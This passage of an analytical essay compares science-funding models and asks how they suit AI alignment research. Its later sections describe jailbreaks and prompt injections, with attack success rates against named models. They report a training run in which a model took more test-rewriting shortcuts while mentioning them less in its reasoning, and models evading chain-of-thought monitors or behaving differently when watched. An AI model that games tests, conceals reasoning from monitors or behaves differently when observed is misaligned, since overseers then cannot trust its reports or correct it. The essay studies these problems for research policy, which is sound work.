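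One weakness of Brandt's example is that she finds out within one period whether the new method works, whereas Perutz waited 16 years for a usable one. Scientists also worry about more than grants. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, a paper on science philanthropy, argues that they respond rationally to whatever hiring, promotion and grant renewal reward. A grant that allows for slow results does little to reassure an assistant professor whose university will decide on a permanent post before the results arrive.

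### The Howard Hughes investigators

In the 1990s, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute treated scientists much as Manso recommends. It appointed them for five years at a time and let them change direction whenever they liked. The first review was fairly forgiving, and the second, after about ten years, was much stricter. Scientists who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

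*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether this made a difference by comparing 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Howard Hughes investigators, and looked at how each group's publications changed over time.

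After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the prize winners, and 96 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also had 35 per cent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that received fewer citations than the scientist's least successful earlier work. The investigators changed the subjects of their papers more often, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

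Azoulay and colleagues saw the extra flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, because choosing better scientists would not by itself be expected to produce more failures. But the investigators also published 39 per cent more papers, so 35 per cent more flops is weak evidence that a larger share of their work failed. The change in their subjects is better evidence that they were exploring.

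A second comparison group consisted of 92 scientists who held NIH's MERIT award, as MIT News reported. The Howard Hughes advantage was weaker against them. NIH gives MERIT awards to established grant holders with excellent scores and extends their funding for up to five years without a new competition. Manso's model would predict a smaller difference because these scientists already had some of the security that Howard Hughes offered. But the difference would also be smaller if the MERIT scientists were better than the prize winners and the first comparison had overstated the Howard Hughes advantage.

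Nintil thinks the headline figure is probably too high. Before their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators had, on average, 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the prize winners. The statistical weighting can adjust only for what is in the data, such as publications and NIH money. The institute's judges knew much more about the candidates, and Azoulay and colleagues' model of who would be chosen explained only 16 per cent of the variation.

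Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers. Among a hundred managers with excellent results over the past five years, some are skilled and others have been lucky, but their records look the same. The lucky ones later fall back to average. If the Howard Hughes judges could spot the skilled scientists, their choices would pull ahead of the others even if the award did nothing. This may have happened, since the investigators' output of top papers seems to have been rising before their appointment, while the prize winners' output later declined. A simpler calculation, which is less sensitive to such trends, reduces the advantage from 96 to 43 per cent.

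The study also can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. Nintil puts the Howard Hughes award at around $1 million a year, and Azoulay and colleagues lacked the budget data to compare laboratories of the same size. Fame may also have contributed. *The missing Nobels*, a review of research on scientific prizes, cites evidence that when someone becomes a Howard Hughes investigator, other scientists' papers on related subjects lose citations. Some of the citation gap may therefore reflect attention shifting from those scientists to the investigators.

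Patient, flexible funding probably led some excellent scientists to try more new things, and quite possibly led to more important papers. The size of the effect is very uncertain. Nobody has randomly assigned scientists to the two kinds of funding, which would be the way to settle it.

### Does patient funding work on a larger scale?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose about 20 investigators a year, while NIH gave R01 grants to about 2,000 new investigators. The institute interviewed its candidates, which a public agency could hardly do for 50,000 applications. The next 2,000 scientists might also gain less from research freedom than the best 20.

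NIH has tried a small version of its own, the Director's Pioneer Award, worth about $700,000 a year for five years. Evaluators asked 94 experts to rate papers by the 35 scientists who received it between 2004 and 2006 and by comparison groups. The experts rated the Pioneers' papers well above those of similar scientists with R01 grants. Half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1 per cent of journals, against 30 per cent for the similar scientists. But when the evaluators compared the Pioneer programme with random sets of R01 grants that cost the same, most of the sets received more citations in total. A funder who wants the most useful research for its money would probably choose the ordinary grants. The result matters less to a funder who wants a few exceptional discoveries, although the Pioneers, too, were better than the comparison groups to begin with.

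An earlier evaluation found that four-fifths of the scientists who applied unsuccessfully for a Pioneer award pursued the idea anyway, at least in part, by using other grants or working without funding. A quarter pursued it completely. This suggests that rejection by one panel often doesn't end work on an idea, at least for well-established scientists in a country with many sources of money. But Boudreau and colleagues cite older research in which scientists abandoned between a third and a half of their rejected projects.

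Canada's federal health research agency put about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget into seven-year grants based largely on the scientist's record. It later ended the scheme because of concerns about how the money was divided between men and women and among subjects and universities. Nintil found no study of whether the research was any better.

### Neural networks in Canada

A much smaller Canadian programme supported scientists whose whole subject was out of favour. By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and rival methods often worked better and had clearer mathematics. A panel of leading researchers would have had good reasons to give a neural network proposal a low score.

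In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. They kept their university posts, and CIFAR gave them modest research money and paid for regular meetings where they and their students could compare results. Reviewers judged the programme as a whole every few years, so members did not have to convince sceptical colleagues of the merits of each experiment.

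In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way of training deep networks one layer at a time, which encouraged others to return to the subject. In 2012 he and two students won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began hiring neural-network researchers in large numbers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

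CIFAR deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The network that won in 2012 relied on fast graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled photographs that other people had built, and it did not use the layer-by-layer method from 2006. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was outside the programme, was also winning image-recognition contests with neural networks by 2011. CIFAR's members also had ordinary grants from other funders throughout, so they still had some investigator-led funding.

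The programme's main contribution was probably to keep a scattered group of researchers in touch and make an unpopular subject look like a reasonable career for their students. This cost so little that CIFAR could have absorbed the loss if neural networks had failed. Most of the many other programmes it has run are far less well known.

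## Which model produced the most breakthroughs?

Nobody has counted breakthroughs per dollar under mission agencies, block grants and investigator-led grants. The best-known attempts to settle the question instead compared research done with and without a practical use in mind. In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers traced finished products back to the research behind them and asked which kind it was. The Pentagon's teams gave almost all the credit to research with a practical aim, while a rival study for the NSF gave most of it to research without one. Much of the disagreement came from how far back each team looked and which products it chose.

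### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know what it had got for its research money. Teams drawn mainly from its own scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, sea mines and a howitzer. According to the final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a team compared each weapon with the one it replaced and listed what was new. It asked the engineers where each new part or technique had come from, then interviewed the people they named, and so on until it reached whoever had the original idea. The teams counted each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, as one "event".

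The teams had about three months for each weapon. They documented 710 events, probably between a third and a half of what a longer search would have found, and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. The researchers had been working towards the needs of a particular system in 61 per cent of cases, and towards a more general technical need in another 27 per cent. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3 per cent of the events (about two) came from undirected science.

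The project used "undirected" to mean work outside any programme that a mission agency coordinated, typically a small study by one or two university scientists. This is close to investigator-led grant research, so the result looked like bad news for the NSF.

But the teams traced most technology back only to 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. The project estimated that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected basic research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected work that mattered would therefore have happened too early to count. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this and wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

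Older science also gets overlooked because everybody has learned it. A missile designer who applies Newton's laws, for example, doesn't think of Newton as a contributor. *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick et al., 1965), a pilot study for Hindsight, found that engineers usually didn't know whose basic research they were using, because it had reached them through textbooks.

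The choice of weapons pushed the result in the same direction. Most of the 20 were improved versions of existing weapons, and improving a howitzer mostly takes engineering. The teams also gave every event the same weight, so learning to weld aluminium for the howitzer counted as much as the transistor. The final report defends this by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if all the other components were still large and heavy. That is true of a single missile, but the transistor also changed nearly every other machine with electronics in it.

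Two of Hindsight's less famous findings are more useful for comparing funders. First, the Defense Department paid for 85 per cent of the events but provided only a little over 60 per cent of the relevant American research money. Hindsight's teams were department staff, who may have found the department's contractors easiest to trace. Even so, a funder with an unusual problem probably can't rely on other people to solve it by accident. Second, universities, companies and military laboratories each produced a share of the events within a few percentage points of their share of the money. The project could not judge ordinary university departments this way, because three-quarters of the events credited to universities came from their attached technical centres or from work with a clear mission.

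### TRACES

The NSF commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. Its researchers chose five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used for memory in early computers), and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). They charted the history of each and sorted the events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development.

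The TRACES study set no 20-year limit, and some of its events date from the 1850s. Its ferrites chart begins with studies of crystals in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The figures in TRACES give a rough idea of how much the time window matters. About 70 per cent of an innovation's non-mission events had happened by 20 years before it, compared with 38 per cent of its mission-oriented ones. If there were 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, a team that looked back only 20 years would miss 49 of those 70 and at most about 11 of the other 30. The non-mission share would fall from 70 per cent to about half.

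Half is still far more than 0.3 per cent, so the window can't explain the whole difference. TRACES picked new kinds of invention, whereas Hindsight mostly picked upgrades, and "non-mission" is a looser category than Hindsight's "undirected". Each sponsor also had an interest in its study's findings, which favoured research the Pentagon directed in one case and the kind the NSF funded in the other. NSF officials had objected to a draft of the Hindsight report, and the Pentagon rewrote the report's passage on undirected research before publishing it.

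### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical scientists, worried that politicians would apply Hindsight's conclusions to medicine. For a paper in *Science* in 1976, they took the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease and asked experts to help them find the research behind each one. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on animal research, puts the number of publications involved at 2,500. Comroe and Dripps selected a set of key articles from the literature, with no fixed starting date, and classified them.

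Comroe and Dripps judged that 62 per cent of the key articles reported basic research and that 41 per cent had no clinical aim at the time. So at least 21 per cent were basic research done with a clinical aim. For example, a scientist might study how a heart cell works because she wants to treat heart failure. Hindsight would have counted her work as directed, and Comroe and Dripps would have counted it as basic, so the two studies could classify the same paper differently.

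Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that its method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then surveyed experts to identify five major advances and used publication databases to trace the research behind them. About 17 years back, between 2 and 21 per cent of that research was basic. They warn against reading too much into these figures, which depend on how a computer search sorts papers into basic and clinical. Seventeen years is also a short window for medicine. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* cites an analysis in which the main publications behind a recent cancer drug, ipilimumab, spanned 46 years, and those behind a cystic fibrosis drug spanned 47.

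### Why the successes can't be compared directly

Hindsight, TRACES and Comroe and Dripps all started from things that worked. Bastress and colleagues say they gathered no control sample of failed or unused projects. Without the failures, a count of successes can mislead. Suppose 200 laboratories work under one model, each with a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and 10 work under another, each with a 10 per cent chance. On average, the first group will produce two breakthroughs and the second one. A historian who counts breakthroughs will prefer the first model, although a laboratory under the second is ten times as likely to succeed. The histories of DARPA, Bell Laboratories and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology have the same weakness.

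Differences in budgets and dates make the comparison just as difficult. ARPA's computing office had plenty of money and few others working in its field, whereas Perutz started before anyone had a fast computer. If ARPA had funded haemoglobin research and the MRC had funded computer networks, both might have done well or badly for reasons unrelated to how they distributed money.

Most breakthroughs also had more than one funder. Telephone customers paid for the research that produced the transistor, but the National Research Council notes that defence money largely supported the new field of semiconductors in its early years. ARPA built the ARPANET, and the National Science Foundation says it brought the network to university researchers. Hindsight's teams found, in a sample of important scientific contributions, that the scientist who turned out to be right had disagreed with colleagues about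 the approach, moved elsewhere and found new funding. The final report, from an agency that had itself paid for most of the work, concluded that every field needs several sources of funding.

The National Science Board (1977), which governs the NSF, tried to trace the funding of individual discoveries in a report to Congress. Its staff asked 119 scientists to name the most important advances since about 1955 in astronomy, chemistry, earth sciences and mathematics. The 67 who sent lists named 426 advances, and the staff studied the 85 that at least two of them mentioned. The NSF had helped to pay for 50 per cent of those in mathematics, 35 per cent in earth sciences, 29 per cent in astronomy and 12 per cent in chemistry. In each field, this was more than the NSF's share of spending on basic research.

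This is mildly encouraging for investigator-led grants, but the NSF was assessing itself, its staff had chosen the experts, and the report did not show what the NSF's other grants had achieved. Only about half of the 85 advances came directly from a research proposal. The rest were unexpected or grew out of a general line of work. The staff found only one advance whose author had asked the NSF for money and been refused, but a scientist who gave up after a refusal would not have appeared on the list.

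The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of funding methods within one agency, described by Grant and colleagues. The US National Cancer Institute traced 13 advances in cancer research to the papers behind them and to the type of support each had received. All the types had contributed significantly, and investigator-led project grants and the institute's own laboratories were among the most effective.

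### Rare successes hide real differences

Breakthroughs are so uncommon that comparing funding models would be statistically difficult even with a complete record of failures. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* follows 101 papers, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major treatment or means of prevention. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the ideas in randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were licensed for use, and one came into wide use.

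Suppose that one funding model produces 1 breakthrough per 1,000 projects and another produces 2, and that each funds 1,000 projects. The second model is twice as good, and a funder would very much like to know that. The actual numbers will vary by chance around averages of 1 and 2. To find how often the better model comes out ahead, take each number of breakthroughs that the weaker one might produce, multiply its probability by the chance that the better one produces more, and add the results:

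0.368 × 0.865 + 0.368 × 0.594 + 0.184 × 0.323 + … ≈ 0.61.

The weaker model produces no breakthroughs 36.8 per cent of the time. The better model produces more breakthroughs than the weaker one only about 61 per cent of the time, ties about 21 per cent of the time, and produces fewer about 18 per cent of the time. For the better model to produce more 95 per cent of the time, each would need to fund roughly 9,000 projects, whereas ARPA-E has funded about 1,700.

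This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what a breakthrough is, and that the two models receive equally good people and equally hard problems. Real comparisons are less reliable because these assumptions don't fully hold. Studies that count papers, patents or citations have more data, so they can find differences between groups of a few hundred scientists, but they have to assume that the model with more highly cited papers will also produce more rare discoveries.

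### The cases side by side

The cases can still help show which model suited which problem. In the table, "Years" is the time from the date in the first column to the first major result.

| Case | The problem at the start | Model | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | Well specified, basic science known | Crash programme | 4 | Succeeded |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Well specified, basic technology known | Crash programme | 8 | Succeeded |
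| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Well specified | Crash programme | Under 1 | Succeeded |
| Human cancer viruses, 1964 | Clear goal, but no sign that the virus existed | Crash programme | – | Missed its goal, left useful techniques |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Poorly specified | Crash programme | 6, for speech recognition | Missed its main goal, some useful products |
| ARPA's computing office, 1962 | Poorly specified | Mission agency with loose, long grants | About 7, for the ARPANET | Interactive computing, the start of the internet |
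| Explainable AI, 2017 | Poorly specified | Mission agency, closely managed | 3 to 4 | Some useful techniques, no general method |
| Haemoglobin, 1937 | Clear goal, no known method | Block grant from 1947 | About 22 | Succeeded |
| Transistor, 1945 | Clear need, no known device | Block funding | About 2 | Succeeded |
| Nuclear strategy at RAND, 1946 | Poorly specified | Block contract | 5 to 8 | Influential, hard to judge |
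| Gene targeting, 1980 | Clear goal, reviewers thought it hopeless | Investigator-led grant | 4 | Succeeded |
| Neural networks at CIFAR, 2004 | Poorly specified | Small long-term programme plus ordinary grants | 2, for a training method | Helped to revive the field |

The clearest pattern is among the crash programmes. Three of the five succeeded, and in those three scientists already knew most of what they needed. The two that failed depended on discoveries that nobody knew how to make. If success were unrelated to the state of the science, the two failures would still have a one in ten chance of falling on exactly those programmes. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, particularly since people usually pick these examples to make this very point. It is more convincing given why the two failed. Managers can't schedule a discovery, and that is probably true of other programmes as well.

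There is weaker evidence that patient, flexible funding suits poorly specified problems. ARPA's computing office, RAND and CIFAR all gave capable people several years and a broad theme, and all three had lasting influence. Strategic Computing and Explainable AI managed their contractors more closely and achieved less of what they set out to do. But this comparison favours programmes without specific targets, because they have none to miss. Licklider promised no particular machine, so anything useful his office produced counts as a success. If DARPA had described Strategic Computing as a general effort to improve computing, its speech recognition and military planning systems might look like a respectable return.

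Several cases don't fit. Finding the structure of haemoglobin was a well-specified problem, yet it needed more patience than anything else in the table. Capecchi succeeded with an ordinary project grant, the internet's protocols were developed during one of DARPA's stricter periods, and the World Wide Web had hardly any funding.

Hindsight's teams also found that programmes with a specific military goal could produce a great deal of general knowledge if researchers were free to try several approaches. Their best example was the Air Force's Navaho missile. When the programme began, nobody knew how to guide or propel such a missile over the required distance, so the Air Force paid for competing solutions to both problems. It cancelled the missile in 1957, but other weapons used the guidance and rocket technology. Navaho failed to meet its stated goal, but a funder who wanted better rockets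 would have considered the money well spent.

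## Is alignment the kind of problem these models solved?

Americans in the 1970s often asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix the poverty and bad schools of its inner cities. The economist Richard Nelson wrote a book about this question, *The Moon and the Ghetto*. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts medicine, which has learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, with schooling, where methods have improved very little.

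People care about both reaching the Moon and improving schools, so importance doesn't explain the difference in progress. NASA had to build a machine for its own use, and everyone would see whether it worked. A better way of teaching has to succeed with thousands of different teachers, while parents and officials disagree about what a good education is. If alignment is more like the Moon landing, a funder with enough money and good managers can expect results, but if it is more like schooling, the same funder could run an excellent programme and make little progress.

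### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, published three rules in *Nature* for predicting when research will solve a social problem fairly quickly. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains the rules by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading.

The technology itself has to produce most of the effect that solves the problem. A vaccine produces nearly all of it, so it protects people even in a badly run health system, whereas the results of a reading method depend on the teacher, the class and what happens at home.

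People also need clear criteria for judging the result. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Vaccine Exception* points out that everyone can see whether vaccinated people are protected. The benefit of a face mask is far harder to measure because it depends on the mask's material, how people wear it, how close together they stand and much else.

Finally, researchers need a working technical core that they can standardise and improve. Folk wisdom and trial and error produced the first vaccine more than 200 years ago, and scientists have been building on it since. No reading method has given researchers a similar core to build on, and Sarewitz and Nelson see no compelling evidence that the teaching of reading has improved in a century.

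They leave room for funders to support problems that fail these tests, but want funders to describe that work honestly, as building basic knowledge that might pay off in the long term and might well fail. The National Cancer Institute could have described its search for human cancer viruses that way in 1964, although it might then have received less money.

The rules are only a rough guide. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that meeting them does not guarantee success and that inventors sometimes succeed without meeting them. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no earlier device to improve. Almudi and his colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, then funding several of the others in parallel.

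In their formal version, experts rate each route from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the ratings are multiplied, so a zero on any rule gives a zero overall. A route that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 ends up with 0.08, although its average is 0.63. Volta's battery would have scored close to zero, so a funder who applied this method strictly would have turned him down.

### Four strands of alignment research

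In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research on them, divides alignment into two goals. The first is to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and the second is to design systems that don't try. Researchers can test safeguards by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether the safeguards stop it. Showing that a model will never try to misbehave is much harder, because the claim covers situations nobody has thought of.

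Four strands of research contribute to these goals, and they do very differently on Sarewitz and Nelson's rules.

**Robustness to adversarial inputs** means that a model keeps behaving properly when someone designs an input to make it misbehave. An attacker might talk a chatbot out of its safety rules (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read (a prompt injection). Researchers can measure progress by how often attacks succeed and how long they take to find. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one. That was about a 40-fold improvement, but the testers still got round every system. In a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan,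 attacks succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Google results reported by the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang.

A rate of 0.7 per cent sounds safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.7 per cent chance, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

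1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but a defence may also block a whole type of attack however often someone tries it. No test covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Still, everyone can recognise a successful attack, and companies already have defences they can improve. Robustness therefore does well on clear criteria and a technical core, but less well on cause and effect, because researchers often can't explain why a particular attack works.

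Interpretability makes progress when a researcher can identify the internal activity behind a model's behaviour and correctly predict what changing that activity will do. Brandt, the laboratory head who studies AI explanations, could train a model to give false explanations, ask a colleague to build a detector, and count how many the detector catches. But it might miss false explanations she had not trained in, because those might look different inside the model.

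Interpretability researchers have no way to measure how much of a model remains unexplained. They might explain 20 behaviours perfectly and know nothing about the twenty-first, and there is no agreed list of everything that needs explaining. Interpretability directly studies cause and effect, so it could do very well under a rule that favours such research. It has some working techniques, but researchers disagree about which ones to build on, and the field has no general criterion for success.

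**Oversight of systems that outperform their overseers** covers cases such as an AI agent that writes 200,000 lines of code overnight and programs better than the person checking it. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. Researchers can test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, and count how often the judge gets them right. They can also tell a model to break a rule and measure how often a monitoring system detects it.

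In real use, though, nobody will know the right answer, so researchers cannot measure the method's error rate there. Companies already monitor their agents, which gives this strand the beginnings of a technical core. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Like a reading method, monitoring also works only if the company runs it properly and somebody acts on the warnings.

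**Theory** could provide confidence in a system before anyone builds it. Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus set up in 2026, works on this. It wants to prove, for example, that with enough training and data, a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level. Mathematicians have proved similar things about some simpler learning methods but not about neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to do so either. It plans to assume that training behaves in certain ways, prove guarantees from those assumptions, and then bring real training closer to them. Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they intend to pursue several.

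Researchers can check whether such a proof is valid and test some of its assumptions on existing models, but they cannot test those assumptions on a system that doesn't exist yet. A good theory would capture cause and effect better than anything else in alignment, but researchers don't yet have a working core to improve.

| Strand | What counts as progress | What researchers can measure in 2026 | What they can't measure | Sarewitz and Nelson's rules |
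|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Attacks succeed less often and take longer to find | Success rates and search times for known kinds of attack | Resistance to attacks nobody has tried | Clear criteria and a working core; cause and effect partly understood |
| Interpretability | Correct predictions of what a change inside the model will do | The effects of such changes; success at finding planted flaws | How much of the model remains unexplained | Aims at cause and effect; no general criterion; disputed core |
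| Oversight | Weaker overseers catch a stronger system's errors | Catch rates in staged tests | Catch rates when nobody knows the answer | Early core; clear criteria only in staged tests; results depend on the people using it |
| Theory | Proofs with assumptions closer to real systems | Whether a proof is valid | Whether its assumptions will hold for a future system | Could capture cause and effect; no working core |

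An ARPA-style programme needs a mission that breaks down into measurable goals. A mission agency could set targets for robustness without much trouble, but it would struggle to set them for the other three.

### Measures that mislead

Even what researchers can measure may mislead them, because training changes the models they are measuring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies use that text to catch misbehaviour. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts, such as rewriting a program's tests instead of fixing the program, accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

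According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. If it had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

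Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was one small run, separate from any product.

Models may also become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew partly on interviews with 25 experts, warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that this was happening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

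Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing down any working, which leaves less for a monitor to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed six-minute problems. Newer models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and models sometimes behave differently when monitored. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide things in ordinary use.

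Medicine rarely has this difficulty. A vaccine trial counts who falls ill, and the counting doesn't change how the virus behaves. DARPA's speech researchers could use the same test for years because a program that recognised the words on the test was doing what they wanted. But an alignment researcher who finds a good measure has to keep it out of training, or the model may learn to score well on it without behaving better, for example by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

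### What experts thought $10 million could achieve

Funders can also ask specialists where money would help. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and asked experts to rate those they knew about. Respondents rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed, on the same scale, that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

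Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked highest. Tests for dangerous abilities also rated very highly, and theory about why neural networks learn came last. Ratings for areas in the four strands were more mixed.

| Strand | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Most ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
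| Interpretability | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Interpretability | Tracing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |
| Oversight | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Oversight | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Theory | Building verifiable AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Theory | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |

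These figures come from only 53 of the 515 researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited, most of whom had published in the listed areas. The respondents may have favoured their own subjects. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth place. The survey also closed in March 2025. Experts agreed more about monitoring AI agents than about almost any other area, and AISI has since found that monitoring is getting harder.

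The tractability question was worded in terms of *measurable* progress within two years, which also favoured some kinds of research. An area without good measures of progress would score badly even if funding it did a lot of good.

The spread of the ratings may be more useful to a funder than the averages. On a five-point scale, the variance is about 4 when experts split evenly between 1 and 5. It was 2.8 for verifiable architectures, the highest in the survey, and 2.6 for tracing features and circuits. Some experts evidently thought this work excellent and others nearly worthless, so the averages made both areas look mediocre. An ARPA-E programme director might have looked at them more closely because of that disagreement. However, experts mostly agreed on the value of validating interpretability methods, which includes developing the criteria and benchmarks that the field lacks.

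O'Brien and colleagues also identified areas that experts rated as very important but hard to advance with $10 million, and suggested larger programmes lasting several years for them. These include securing the hardware and software supply chain, protecting model weights, understanding how models reason, and finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. A low tractability score could mean that a job is expensive or that nobody knows how to do it. Securing a supply chain is a huge engineering task, but security engineers can list much of what it involves. A bigger budget would do less for research on how models reason if researchers still had no way to tell whether they were right.

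### Mathematics or an immature science?

Much of the disagreement about funding alignment research is about whether outsiders can tell good work from bad. People who compare alignment with mathematics are optimistic. Mathematicians can follow a proof line by line and agree on whether it is valid, so a funder can give talented people secure jobs and rely on their colleagues to judge the results. France has done this with many permanent research posts, and by 2022 it had won nearly as many Fields Medals as the much larger United States. On this view, more money and more secure jobs would bring more people to alignment, and some of them would do good work.

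Sceptics reply that an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics about an imaginary agent unlike any AI system anyone will build. Referees can check the proof but have no similar procedure for checking its relevance. On this view, the field is more like an immature science, where researchers still disagree about what to measure and a group can work for years on an idea that turns out not to matter. Secure jobs would protect such groups along with the good ones.

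Some solutions are harder to check than to find, though the reverse is more common. Anyone can write a program that is certain to stop, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking whether an arbitrary AI model is safe may be similarly hard.

Turing's result is about arbitrary programs, but engineers choose what they build. A programmer can avoid the problem by using a restricted language in which every program stops. Research on verifiable AI architectures depends on a similar hope, that developers could build powerful systems that people can check. This approach would help only if those systems could compete with the ones companies build now, which may be why experts disagree about it so strongly.

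Resolution takes a position between the optimists and the sceptics. Its founders write that, for deciding which research directions deserve more work, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They accept that their proofs will describe simplified versions of reality and can never justify complete confidence without further tests. They suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. Valid proofs are becoming easier to produce, because AI systems can now prove difficult theorems and computers can check many of the proofs, but someone still has to decide whether "unsafe behaviour" in the theorem means what people are worried about.

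The optimists are right about many individual results. A referee can confirm that an attack failed, that a proof holds, or that suppressing a pattern inside a model changed its reports. The sceptics' objection applies to whether a hundred such results together mean that a model will behave well in a situation nobody has tested. No panel or programme manager can settle that yet. A funder can reasonably ask grant holders for results that others can check, but it shouldn't pay them to promise a solution by a particular date.

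## Who funds alignment research now, and by which model?

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that hopes to prove guarantees about how AI systems behave. Earlier that year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners divided just over £27 million (about $36 million) among some 60 projects. The US government's programme, AI Forge, had a list of research topics but no projects under way in late August.

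These awards follow three models, and the funder's name is a poor guide to which one applies. AISI is a mission agency because the government has given it a practical goal and it chooses its own topics. But it lets outside researchers propose projects, much as the Office of Naval Research did in the 1940s. Brandt, the laboratory head who studies AI explanations, would care less about who funds the work than about who chooses the question, how long the money lasts and who can stop the work.

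### Grants for projects that researchers propose

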